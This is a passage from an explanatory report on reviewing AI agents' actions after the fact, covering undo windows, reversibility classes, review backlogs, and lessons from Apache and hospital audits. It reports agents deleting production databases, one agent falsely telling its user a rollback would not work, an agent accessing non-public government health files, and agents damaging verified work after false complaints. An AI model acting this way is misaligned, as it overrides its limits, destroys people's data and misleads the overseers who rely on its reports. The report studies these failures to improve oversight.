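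An experiment with AI agents would randomly give some participants a working undo function and tell the others that all changes are final. Participants would first choose which of several tasks to delegate, with some of their pay depending on the outcome, to show whether undo leads them to delegate more tasks or riskier ones. Everyone would then review the same finished tasks with the same planted faults. If participants reviewed only the tasks they had delegated, a lower detection rate might only mean that people with undo had chosen harder tasks.

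The experiment should also vary who pays for a reversal. If participants become less careful even when they pay for it themselves, they are compensating for lower risk. If they become less careful only when somebody else pays, the problem is moral hazard, and a deductible that makes them pay part of the cost might help. Several sessions would be better than one, because people may need to see undo work a few times before they rely on it.

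Such a study would have to be fairly large. If each participant reviews one planted fault, about 97 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of faults caught, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 50% would take nearly 390 people per group. A company that sells an agent could easily reach these numbers by first giving a new undo feature to randomly chosen accounts, but it would still need to plant harmless faults to know what its users had missed.

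## How long can review wait before a change can no longer be undone?

Waghmare and Sufi set out three requirements for exact restoration: a saved prior state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. All three can hold when an agent acts and fail a week later, because hosting companies delete old backups, employees lose access to systems, and customers open their email. Review can wait only while all three still hold, and for some actions they never do.

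### Five classes of action

In the same paper, from November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi sorted agents' actions into five classes by what a person could do about them afterwards. They also drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software.

| Class | What a person can do afterwards | Suggested freedom for the agent | Tools |
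|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Put back the exact prior state without help | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recover only through other people, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | 39 |
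| R4, irreversible | Neither recall the effect nor make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

Compensation may leave more effects in place than the user expects. If the online shop charges a former customer and refunds the money the next day, the balance is right again, but the customer has seen the charge and may have paid an overdraft fee. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund doesn't show that the remaining consequences are small, and that a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

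An action's class also depends on what the user has prepared. The draft rates a tool for writing to a database as irreversible, because its changes take effect at once and it doesn't save the old values. A system that saves them first can treat the same change as restorable. Saving a copy can't make an action restorable if the action discloses something.

A product that relies on review after release uses "act, then notify". The suggested policy allows this for only 31 of the 203 tools that change anything, or about 15%.

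That share may be too generous. Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft ratings and gave his own for 148 tools. Of his ratings, 75 (51%) matched the draft, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft rated restorable. He kept one in that class and moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible.

This check was weak because Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the result as a measure of accuracy or of agreement between independent reviewers. Many of the differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change or who could reverse it. A user who knows only a tool's name would have to guess at the same things.

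The ratings also don't account for how often agents use each tool. Only 0.8% of the real actions in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, compared with 21% of the tools here. Both figures can be right if agents mostly read and edit files and only occasionally send a message or delete an account. In that case, a reviewer can undo most of what an agent does, but may have little or no time to undo the few actions that matter most.

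### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo works when someone else has continued working after the agent. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, and sometimes a second, legitimate edit followed. The researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, and each gave the same result in all four versions of the file.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
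|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original returns | The original returns | The original returns |
| In another paragraph | The later edit is lost | The file stays as it is | Only the agent's edit goes |
| On the same line | The later edit is lost | The file stays as it is | The file stays as it is |

Restoring the whole file always brought back the original text, so a test that checked only for that text would have passed every time. The two more careful methods never destroyed later work but sometimes left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix.

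The same thing happened with code and databases. After a colleague added a commit (a saved set of changes) on top of the agent's, the standard command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's and left the agent's. When an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row, deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before but also deleted that person's row.

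The most useful result for the shop concerns updates to existing records. The researchers saved the old values and wrote a reverse update that restored a record only if it still held the agent's value, so it didn't overwrite later edits. This worked even after somebody had edited a different record. The shop could use the same method to take 600 former customers off the paying list without cancelling anyone who had since signed up again.

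These were small, artificial files and databases, chosen because the researchers suspected that undo might fail there. The results show that such failures happen but not how often, and they don't cover two people writing at the same time. But at least one product openly works in the most destructive way. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, a rollback in Replit, a service for building software with an agent, discards every later change, including the user's own edits and any database changes. A reviewer who waits longer will lose more of their own work in such a rollback.

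### The deadline for a review

A reviewer has to notice the mistake, decide what to do and carry out the restoration before the first of three events. With all times measured from the moment the change takes effect, exact restoration is safe if

*notice* + *decide* + *restore* < min(*expiry*, *outside*, *dependent*).

*Expiry* is when the saved state disappears, *outside* is when an outsider first sees or acts on the change, and *dependent* is when someone first makes a later change that depends on it. The first two times on the left make up the review lag.

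| What happens first | Effect on undo |
|---|---|
| The saved state expires | Blocks restoration. Somebody has to rebuild the old state from other records or compensate for the loss |
| An outsider sees or acts on the change | Blocks full restoration. The records can go back, but the outsider still knows or has acted, so only compensation is left for that part |
| A later change depends on it | Makes undo costlier. Somebody has to separate the two changes or redo the later one |

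Suppose the shop's agent updates the customer list at 2 p.m. on Monday. The shop keeps backups for six days, but the billing system charges everyone on the list at midnight, and a colleague will use the list to give out discounts on Wednesday. If the employee needs an hour to decide whether to undo the update and two hours to restore the old list, she has to notice a mistake by 9 p.m., seven hours after the update, to fix it before the billing system runs.

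If she notices on Tuesday, she can still restore the list, but she also has to refund 600 people. By Thursday she has to correct the discounts too. After Sunday she has no backup and must work out who had left from old cancellation messages. The letters that the agent sent to the same people could no longer be undone as soon as somebody opened one.

She can extend some of these deadlines before she is sure anything is wrong. Copying the backup somewhere safe stops it from expiring, and pausing the billing run keeps the change from affecting outsiders. Both take little effort, so a suspicion is reason enough to do them, even if the full review has to wait.

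Restoration can take longer than people expect. A UK Ministry of Justice runbook tells support staff to advise teams to rehearse a database restore in a separate environment, and to touch the live system only after that succeeds. This is sensible, but it means the team restores the database twice. A company that has never tried may not know how many hours to allow for a restore before its deadline.

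### How long undo lasts in practice

Some services publish how long they keep the data needed to undo a change. Railway, which hosts websites and databases, lists separate limits for daily, weekly and monthly backups on its *Backups* documentation page. DBOS, another hosting company, gives free users a shorter period but lets them return to any moment within it, according to its *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*. The table also includes a web form that Waghmare and Sufi tested, because agents that work in a browser often leave text half written.

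| What the user wants back | How long it lasts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaved text in a plain web form, after the tab closes | Until the browser restarts in Chromium and Firefox; already lost in Safari | Waghmare and Sufi |
| An earlier state of a database on DBOS's free plan | 24 hours | DBOS |
| A daily backup on Railway | 6 days | Railway |
| A weekly backup on Railway | 27 days | Railway |
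| A monthly backup on Railway | 89 days | Railway |
| The transcript of a Claude Code session | About 30 days | Manji |

A reviewer can count on less time than the published storage period for backups. Railway makes daily backups and keeps each one for six days. If the agent makes its mistake just before the next backup, the last good copy is already almost a day old and will disappear about five days later. In general, the reviewer can count on the storage period minus the interval between backups, which is 5 days for daily backups, 20 for weekly ones (27 − 7) and 59 for monthly ones (89 − 30).

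Late discovery also means restoring an older backup. If the shop uses all three schedules and notices the mistake after three days, it can restore a backup made less than a day before the mistake and lose at most four days of other changes. After ten days, the daily backups from before the mistake are gone. The latest good weekly backup may be seven days older than the mistake, so restoring all of it could discard 17 days of changes. After 40 days, the shop might have to go back 70 days. Few businesses would accept that, so the backup may become useless for a full rollback long before it expires. Someone could still use it to look up old values and correct individual records.

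A reviewer may need an agent's transcript to decide whether a change was a mistake, even though the transcript can't be used to undo it. When Manji studied the code changes at Bashi AI in October, transcripts survived only from 14 September, although the project had begun on 21 July. Manji could check 342 changes that had come from the technical lead's account with no mark of an agent's involvement, and found that an agent had opened 330 of them. For another 86 such changes, all from before 14 September, the transcripts were gone. The code was still in the version history, where it has no fixed expiry date. A team can therefore lose the evidence of how a change was made while it is still able to undo the change.

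Sent emails don't fit into the table, because Waghmare and Sufi class the delivery of a message to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored copy. An email program that gives users a few seconds to cancel does so by delaying delivery. Money sent by card payment or bank transfer can come back, but usually only if a merchant or a bank agrees. Because the user can't get it back alone, the second requirement for restoration fails from the first day.

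How long someone has to undo a deletion can also depend on how it was carried out. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored beside it, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that car-rental businesses run their reservations and payments on PocketOS's software and that some can't operate without it.

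Railway hosted the database. Users who deleted a database through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, as Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But the agent sent its request through Railway's API, where deletion was immediate. A user who had tried undo on the website would have had good reason to think it worked everywhere.

PocketOS was lucky. Railway first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backup, Tom's Hardware reported, but on 27 April the founder announced that the data was back. According to Abdelwahab, the backups had only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters such as losing a data centre. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

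### A growing backlog

Even a generous undo window is of little use if the review queue grows longer than the window. Suppose agents release 30 changes a day and a team reviews 20, always starting with the oldest. The backlog grows by 10 changes a day. After *t* days it contains 10*t* changes, and a new change has to wait

10*t* ÷ 20 = *t*/2 days.

On day 14 there are 140 changes in the queue, so a change released that day waits seven days for review. If the undo window is also seven days, the team reaches that change just as undo stops working, and every later change waits longer. The team won't see this on day 14, because it is then reviewing changes from about five days earlier, which it can still undo. It opens the first change it can no longer undo on day 21.

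| Undo window | Day from which new changes wait too long |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 |
| 48 hours | 4 |
| 5 days | 10 |
| 7 days | 14 |
| 20 days | 40 |

Deciding and restoring also take time, which makes these dates earlier. If they take one day in total, the seven-day window already fails for changes released on day 12. Doubling the undo window through longer storage doubles the number of days until the team falls too far behind, but doesn't stop it from falling behind.

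The order of review affects how many mistakes a team catches while it can still undo them. A team that starts with the oldest change skips nothing, but after day 14 it reviews none of the new changes in time. If it starts with the newest instead, it can review 20 of each day's 30 changes within about a day, and it catches far more mistakes that it can still undo, but it never gets to the other 10. In the long run, no order can get more than two-thirds of changes reviewed in time unless the team reviews more or the agents release less. A team could also choose which third to skip, instead of leaving it to the time of day at which a change arrives.

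A team that keeps up on average can still review some changes too late to undo them, because changes arrive in bursts and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from a change's release to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (*r* − *a*) days, where *r* is the number of changes the team can review per day and *a* is the number that arrive. If the team can review 20 a day, the average is one day when 19 arrive and five days when 19.8 arrive. A small increase in the agents' output can therefore use up most of an undo window without creating a backlog that keeps growing.

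Real queues rarely grow for months, because people find ways to shorten them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, delays fell again as reviewers left written comments on fewer changes. The calculation leaves this out because it treats every review as equally careful. A team under pressure can keep its review lag short enough to meet the deadline by reading less, but then it misses mistakes.

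### Recoveries and a late discovery

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a period when he had forbidden any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin noticed quickly, but the agent wrongly told him that a rollback wouldn't work. On 18 July he wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, that the rollback had worked.

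Lemkin lost little because he tried the rollback anyway. Another user might have believed the agent and started rebuilding the data by hand, adding changes that a later rollback would erase, or might have given up and let the saved copy expire. The agent's false statement delayed the decision to roll back, which left less time before the deadline. It is therefore safer to check the service's documentation or ask its support staff whether a change can be undone, since an agent that has just made a mistake may also be wrong about how to fix it.

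A second case shows that restoration can take a long time even if the owner notices within minutes. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata, the owner of the course platform DataTalks.Club, describes how a coding agent deleted the platform's database at around 11 p.m. on 26 February 2026. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automatic backups disappeared too, because the same request had told Amazon's cloud service to delete them.

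Amazon's support staff found a copy that the owner couldn't see, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. To get faster help, he had to move to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bills. Because he couldn't restore the copy himself, the deletion was hard to recover from rather than restorable, in Waghmare and Sufi's terms. He had thought it was restorable because he had daily backups, but he had never fully tested restoring one. A program now runs that test every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. If a business has a 24-hour undo window, whether a restore takes half an hour or a day could decide whether it gets its data back.

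In both cases the damage was obvious and inside the owner's own systems. An agent's action on somebody else's system may go unnoticed for much longer. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It first reached the site on 18 June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI learned of this in a review in August, at least 44 days later, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the first access.

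The message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to report the breach to the country's cyber security centre. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and announced an investigation that will also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Tom's Hardware says the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

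A faster review wouldn't have undone the disclosure, which happened as soon as the agent opened the non-public files. But it could have let the agency close the gap in June, before anyone else used it, and look for other effects while the traces were recent. According to Albanese, the agency also said the agent had written files to an internal server, a claim still under investigation in September. If it had, the agency could have removed those files within days instead of leaving them there over the summer.

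The case also shows that review can be delayed at several stages when an agent affects someone outside the company that runs it. OpenAI had to notice what had happened, decide to tell the agency and reach somebody who would act before the agency could begin its own review. An undo window of 30 or even 60 days would have closed before the agency knew there was anything to undo.

### When the repair does the damage

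Undo returns the files to an earlier state, but the agent may make the same mistake again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origins of 95 failed task attempts by multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in something such as the plan or the task description, so the agents would have restarted with the same fault.

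A language model made these judgements, and no person has yet checked a sample of them. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in isolated environments, and almost none of the agents' actions affected a shared system. Wang and colleagues cite research on a further danger for agents with access to real services: an agent that returns to a checkpoint may repeat an action it had already completed, such as a payment, because the checkpoint restores the agent's earlier memory without reversing the payment.

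Instead of undoing a change, a reviewer can tell the agent to fix the problem, which avoids erasing later work. But the reviewer may be wrong about the problem, and agents often go along with mistaken complaints. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 365 tasks and 14 models in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. Each scored run began with verifiably correct work, and the agent was then falsely told that this work had caused a later failure.

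The agent had records that supported its work, but it couldn't reach the system containing the facts that would have shown whether the work was correct. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The share of runs in which agents damaged the correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

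Late review probably makes such false complaints more common. If a page breaks an hour after an agent's change, that change is a likely cause. If it breaks three weeks and 600 changes later, there are many other possible causes, and the reviewer may no longer have the transcript. The experiment didn't vary the delay, but it compared work the agent had just finished with older work that came with saved evidence. Agents gave less weight to the evidence for the fresh work but caused about the same average harm.

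A reviewer's false alarms can therefore cancel the benefit of the faults they find. Suppose 4 of 100 changes are faulty. The reviewer correctly objects to 2 of them, which the agent repairs, but also objects to 5 changes that are fine. If the agent damages 40% of the correct work it is told to fix, it breaks 2 of those 5, and there are again 4 faulty changes. These figures are invented, and 40% is probably too high for ordinary work. Mao and colleagues designed their tasks so that the agent couldn't check the complaint, whereas in ordinary work an agent can often run a test and find that nothing is wrong.

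Mao and colleagues also tested two ways to prevent the damage in two of the models. Without protection, these models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. Instructing them to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced it to 11.9%. The second method brings back the approval prompt, but only for the repair, when the user has already looked at the work and has a particular fault in mind.

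## What happened when hospitals and software projects audited afterwards instead of asking first?

Letting people act first and checking their work later is much older than AI agents. The Apache web server project began doing this with code changes in the late 1990s, and hospitals do it when staff need a patient's record that the computer system would normally block. Apache's developers could remove a bad change, often before it reached the public, but a hospital can't undo the harm to a patient's privacy once an employee has read the record.

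### Commit first, review later at Apache

Apache used two policies. Under review-then-commit, a developer emailed a proposed change to the project's mailing list and committed it, or added it to the shared code, only after others had reviewed it. Under commit-then-review, the developer committed the change immediately, and the version control system emailed the diff to a list for others to read. *Commit-then-Review 1998*, a slide on why to commit first, mentions that the main developers had only fragments of time and that reviews didn't coincide with when people worked. It recommends committing first when agreement is likely.

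Rigby, German and Storey (2008), in *Open source software peer review practices*, compared the two policies using Apache's emails and version history. They concluded that Apache's reviews were efficient and effective, and that a small group of experts did them, choosing which small, self-contained changes to review. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, extended the work to five more projects. Ranges in the table cover the medians of the projects that used each policy.

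| | Review-then-commit | Commit-then-review |
|---|---|---|
| Who could submit a change | Anyone | Developers trusted with commit rights |
| Apache's total, 1996–2005 | 4,600 proposed changes | 32,000 commits |
| Share at Apache that drew a reply | 74% | 8% |
| Size of a reviewed change | 11–32 lines | 12–35 lines |
| Time to the first reply | 2.3–6.5 hours | 1.9–4.0 hours |
| Time to the last reply | 23–46 hours | 5.6–19.4 hours |
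| People replying | Usually 2 | 1 |

Under project policy, the core developers were expected to review every commit, and any one of them could veto a change, which then had to be removed from the shared code. Only 8% of commits got a reply. Developers commented only when they had something to add, so Rigby and colleagues treat a reply as a sign that someone had found a possible problem. The other 92% may have been fine, or nobody may have opened them. When someone approves an agent's pull request without comment, it is equally unclear whether they found no problems or didn't read it.

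Developers told researchers that they would rather ignore a change than rush through it and miss something important. That habit is safe when review comes before the commit, because an ignored proposal stays out of the code, but when review comes afterwards, the unread code stays in.

When reviewers objected to a commit, they did so quickly. Three-quarters of first replies came within about 13 hours, and only 2 to 3% of issues surfaced after more than a week. But these figures leave out problems that nobody noticed.

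One Apache developer feared that the policy would turn into "commit-then-whatever" as the project got busier. Rigby and colleagues found that months with more commits also had more reviews, with a correlation of 0.80 at Apache, and took this as a sign that reviewers kept up. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that, however. Suppose that each month

reviews = 5 + 0.05 × commits.

If a month with 100 commits gets 10 reviews and a month with 200 commits gets 15, commits and reviews are perfectly correlated, but the share of commits with a review falls from 10% to 7.5%.

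The evidence about defects is weaker still, because open-source developers don't record how many they find. Rigby and colleagues instead counted how often reviewers commented within the quoted code, which includes questions and mistaken objections. After adjusting for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and everyone's experience, they found that reviewers raised about a quarter fewer issues when discussing Apache's commits than when discussing its proposals. The other three projects they compared showed the same pattern.

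This could be because reviewers read less carefully or because the changes were safer. If developers committed first when they expected agreement and asked first when they didn't, the commits would have contained less to object to. The archives show that Apache's reviewers found problems quickly when they reviewed changes afterwards, but not what share of all the problems they found.

### Small changes and interested reviewers

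Small changes and experienced authors helped make the policy workable. A reviewer can take in a change of 12 to 35 lines as a whole, whereas many of the agents' pull requests described earlier run to hundreds of lines. In the projects that used commit-then-review, the median author of a reviewed commit had been with the project for between one and a half and three and a half years.

Reviewers picked changes in parts of the code they knew, and most took part in only two or three reviews a month. But in a typical month at Apache, when people replied to 18 commits, one of the most active reviewers would take part in 13 of those discussions. A project that relies on such reviewers has a problem when they leave or get busy.

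Users also usually received a commit only with the next release, although it affected other developers at once. For users, commit-then-review was therefore a form of review before release, provided that someone read the commit in time. The company that He and colleagues studied has no such delay, because it deploys merged changes automatically.

Developers of Apache Commons, a collection of Java components from the same foundation, have recently questioned whether anyone uses the interval. In a message to their mailing list, Piotr (2025) agreed with a colleague that usually only the person preparing a release knows in detail what has changed. For example, the developers of Commons Compress added two dependencies (outside code that the software needs to run) in version 1.26.0, and nobody else noticed at the time. About six months later another developer removed them, and someone voted against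 the removal.

Piotr saw two options. The project could require review before commits, or it could keep committing first and make sure that somebody reads every commit before it reaches a protected branch. No existing tool really enforces the second option, and a single check just before each release would be easier to require but not very thorough. The complaint comes from a supporter of stricter review and describes one group of projects, but it shows that a policy of reviewing afterwards can remain in place after people have stopped reading the commits.

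### Overriding access limits in hospitals

Hospital systems restrict who may open a patient's record, usually by role. But treatment is hard to predict, and a doctor in an emergency may need a record that the rules don't let them open. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, argues that clinicians must be able to bypass the restriction in a crisis, when having the information matters more than privacy. Hospitals therefore let staff authorise themselves, which is often called "breaking the glass", and log the access for a later audit. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, points out that most safety-critical systems refuse access in doubtful cases, whereas health care grants it.

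In computer security, this approach is called optimistic security. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, observed that designers of security systems consider the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of denying it. His access control system assumes that each access is legitimate, and relies on audit and recovery when it isn't.

If an employee changes a record without good reason, the hospital can restore the old text. If the employee only reads the record, the hospital can't undo that, and the audit can lead only to a punishment, an apology or a tighter rule.

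*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital where staff overrode access controls so often and so widely that overrides were no longer exceptions. The log was huge, and many of the reasons recorded in it were uninformative or came from a ready-made list. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing it for misuse was infeasible.

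A study of access control in Norway found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that about 45% of users had done so, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*. If checking each of those 50,000 overrides took five minutes, the review would take over 4,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. An auditor would also learn almost nothing from an override alone, because nearly half the staff use them.

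*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* reached a similar conclusion by simulating a large hospital. Auditing every override was unfeasible, and checking even a few percent was a very large job. The simulation suggested that decision-based access would probably help. With it, a decision about a patient's care opens the record to the people who need it, so fewer of them need an override.

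Norwegian hospitals later adopted decision-based access, but staff still needed overrides extensively, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs these produced. Hystad found this in a thesis by questioning users and administrators in several rounds and taking reports from a hospital's records database. Hystad didn't compare the same hospital before and after the change, so overrides may have become less common but still been too numerous to audit.

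Rostad and Edsberg also found that when staff logged an informative reason for an override, it helped show how the system could meet the same need without one. A team could use an agent's log the same way. If an agent works around the same restriction every day for a good reason, the team can change the rule once instead of judging each case. An agent will readily give a reason for every action, but somebody has to check it against the log.

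### Screening the logs automatically

If people can't read the whole log, software could pick out the suspicious entries. One method compares how each employee uses records with how similar colleagues use them. Someone on a children's ward who opens the records of elderly heart patients would stand out.

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, which reviews such methods, notes that they detect less when trained on inaccurate examples. A hospital that has never audited its overrides properly has few confirmed cases of misuse to train on. Comparing colleagues avoids some of this difficulty, but a bad habit shared by the whole ward will look normal. The problem could be worse with agents, because a company may run hundreds of copies of one model that all make the same mistake.

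Denmark checks the access log against other records instead. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, people get a letter if a general practitioner or specialist who isn't treating them opens their record. The system uses hospital admissions, payments to general practitioners and referrals to specialists to identify who is treating whom. Citizens can also read their own access logs, and auditors check a random sample twice a year. They find a small number of abuses each year, a few of which are serious enough to lead to criminal sentences.

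The letters divide the work among patients, who each have little to read and know better than any auditor whether they visited that doctor. But an employee treating the patient can still read more than the treatment requires without triggering a letter.

The online shop could similarly send each former customer a short notice that their subscription had restarted, and some of the 600 would probably object within hours. The notice would have to go out before the first charge, and it would shift some of the checking onto people who never agreed to use an agent.

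### How agents differ

| | Apache's commits | Hospital overrides | Agents that act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 270 a month | About half of 100,000 records in a Norwegian study | 263 merged changes in two weeks at Bashi AI |
| Who answers for the action | A named developer who had earned commit rights | A named employee, often with no useful reason recorded | A person whose account the agent may also use |
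| What the author stands to lose | Standing in the project | A job or, rarely, their liberty | Nothing comparable |
| Undo | Remove the commit | Restore changed text; nothing can undo reading | Often possible for files, not for disclosures |

On a rough comparison, Apache's reviewers had a much lighter workload than Bashi AI's. In a typical month, 16 people replied to Apache's commits, so there were about 17 commits for each of them. At the pace of those two weeks, each of Bashi AI's three engineers would have had about 190 changes a month to review, some eleven times as many. The real gap is larger, because a merged change can contain several commits and some people read Apache's commits without replying. Apache's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether later review can cope with a busy team of agents.

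The Apache evidence applies more to a team that keeps each agent's changes small, limits their number, and gives them to someone who knows that part of the code and can remove them before a release. The trust among Apache's developers is harder to reproduce. They earned commit rights through their work, and others on the mailing list got to know how they worked. A team can build up a similar record for an agent, but a new version of the model may behave differently under the same name.

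Agents that read confidential files or contact outsiders have more in common with the hospitals. Every override there was tied to a named employee, but the audit still failed because there were too many entries with too little information in them, so clear accountability is not enough. Bashi AI lacked even clear accountability for 71 changes, because their only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

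### Deterrence

An audit can prevent misuse even if it repairs nothing. A nurse who is curious about a neighbour's illness knows that the log will record her name. Let *b* be what satisfying her curiosity is worth to her, *p* the chance that someone identifies the access as improper, and *L* what she would lose if that happened. She has a reason to hold back, apart from her own principles, if

*p* × *L* > *b*.

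Deterrence depends on how likely staff think they are to be caught. If they know that nobody follows up on the log, they have little to fear from it, however severe the official penalty. Letters to patients raise the chance of discovery without requiring more auditors, and an occasional criminal case reminds staff of the penalty. Denmark's experience doesn't show how much either of these deters abuse, because a small number of detected cases could mean that staff behave well or that most abuse goes undetected.

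Deterrence also works better against deliberate misuse than against mistakes. A nurse who snoops in patient records knows she is doing it, but someone who accidentally leaves a condition out of a database command doesn't realize anything is wrong. The prospect of an audit may still make that person check the command again.

None of this applies directly to an agent, which has no job or liberty to lose. Its response to a later review depends on its training and instructions. Training a model on reviewers' verdicts should make it less likely to repeat rejected actions. But reviewers reject only the faults they notice, so the same training could favour faults that are harder to see. Telling an agent that an engineer will check its work might make it more careful, have no effect, or lead it to leave the checking to the engineer. A team would have to test this for each model.

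An audit may still deter the people behind the agent. A developer who must answer for what an agent did has a reason to limit its access and read its changes. Bhatia and Neuman propose a lasting reputation penalty, which would put similar pressure on the company that built the agent. Both kinds of pressure depend on records that connect each action to the person who allowed it.

Strong deterrence also has a drawback. A doctor who fears an investigation may hesitate to open an unconscious patient's record even when she needs it to treat the patient, which is the risk Povey saw in withholding access. Similarly, if developers penalise an agent for everything a reviewer later questions, it might stop to ask before every doubtful step, and its users would be back to clicking through approval prompts.

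## Which ways of reviewing afterwards catch more mistakes?

Apache's users usually received a change only with the next release, so developers had some time to remove mistakes first. A company can give its reviewers similar time by holding back an agent's work until someone has looked at it.

### Holding work back

At the online shop, the agent would work on copies and leave its emails in an outbox. It would ask for approval only before actions that the shop can't hold back or undo, such as closing an account with a supplier.

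This staged release lets reviewers stop every mistake they notice, but it doesn't make mistakes easier to notice. In the invented example near the start, reviewers noticed 40% of mistakes but fixed only 16%. Staging would let them stop all 40%.

Staging takes effort to set up. In its engineering post, Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Many prompts may also remain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of the company's own use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to leave it. At that rate, a session of 59 actions, the typical length in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, would produce about four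 prompts.

Many of these requests are routine network calls, so people could get used to approving them too. Users can allow harmless actions in advance, but Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything. Fatigue could also return when people review outgoing emails. An employee who has found nothing wrong in fifty batches may send the next one without opening it.

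### Checking before a long task ends

If the only review comes at the end, an early mistake can spoil every later step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often people should check agents on multi-step computer tasks. They first watched eight people use commercial agents in 40 trials. When a result looked wrong, participants typically went back to the beginning, searched for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

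The researchers built a model of this routine that picks the checkpoints with the shortest expected total time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*₀*V*(*j*) + Σ *Pₘ*[*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

*C* is the time the check takes, and *P*₀ is the chance that every step since step *i* is correct. *Pₘ* is the chance that the first error occurred at step *m*. In that case the user spends *D* finding the error and *F* explaining the correction, and the agent spends *R* redoing steps *m* to *j*. *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. The sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. Working backwards from the last step gives the best schedule.

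Errors add up quickly over a long task. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the agent completes all ten correctly about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule in a simulated environment with 48 participants. This is the experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite. Each participant supervised shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps, with scheduled checks in some trials and a single check at the end in others. The agent made an error in six of each participant's seven trials.

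Scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because participants had fewer steps to consider.

These results show that earlier checks save work, but not that people catch more mistakes. The model assumes that users recognise every error they look at. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. In two of these, it was unclear whether a slightly more expensive hotel counted as a mistake. In the other three, participants saw that a game had gone wrong but not where the problem began.

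The schedule also suits unreliable agents best. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, a 12-step task would finish without an error 89% of the time, and most checks would find nothing. Users might then start clicking through them like any other prompt. Because the scheduling model is based only on time, it would give little protection against an email that takes seconds to send but does lasting harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for more than time and require a check before every high-stakes action.

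### Letting another model check first

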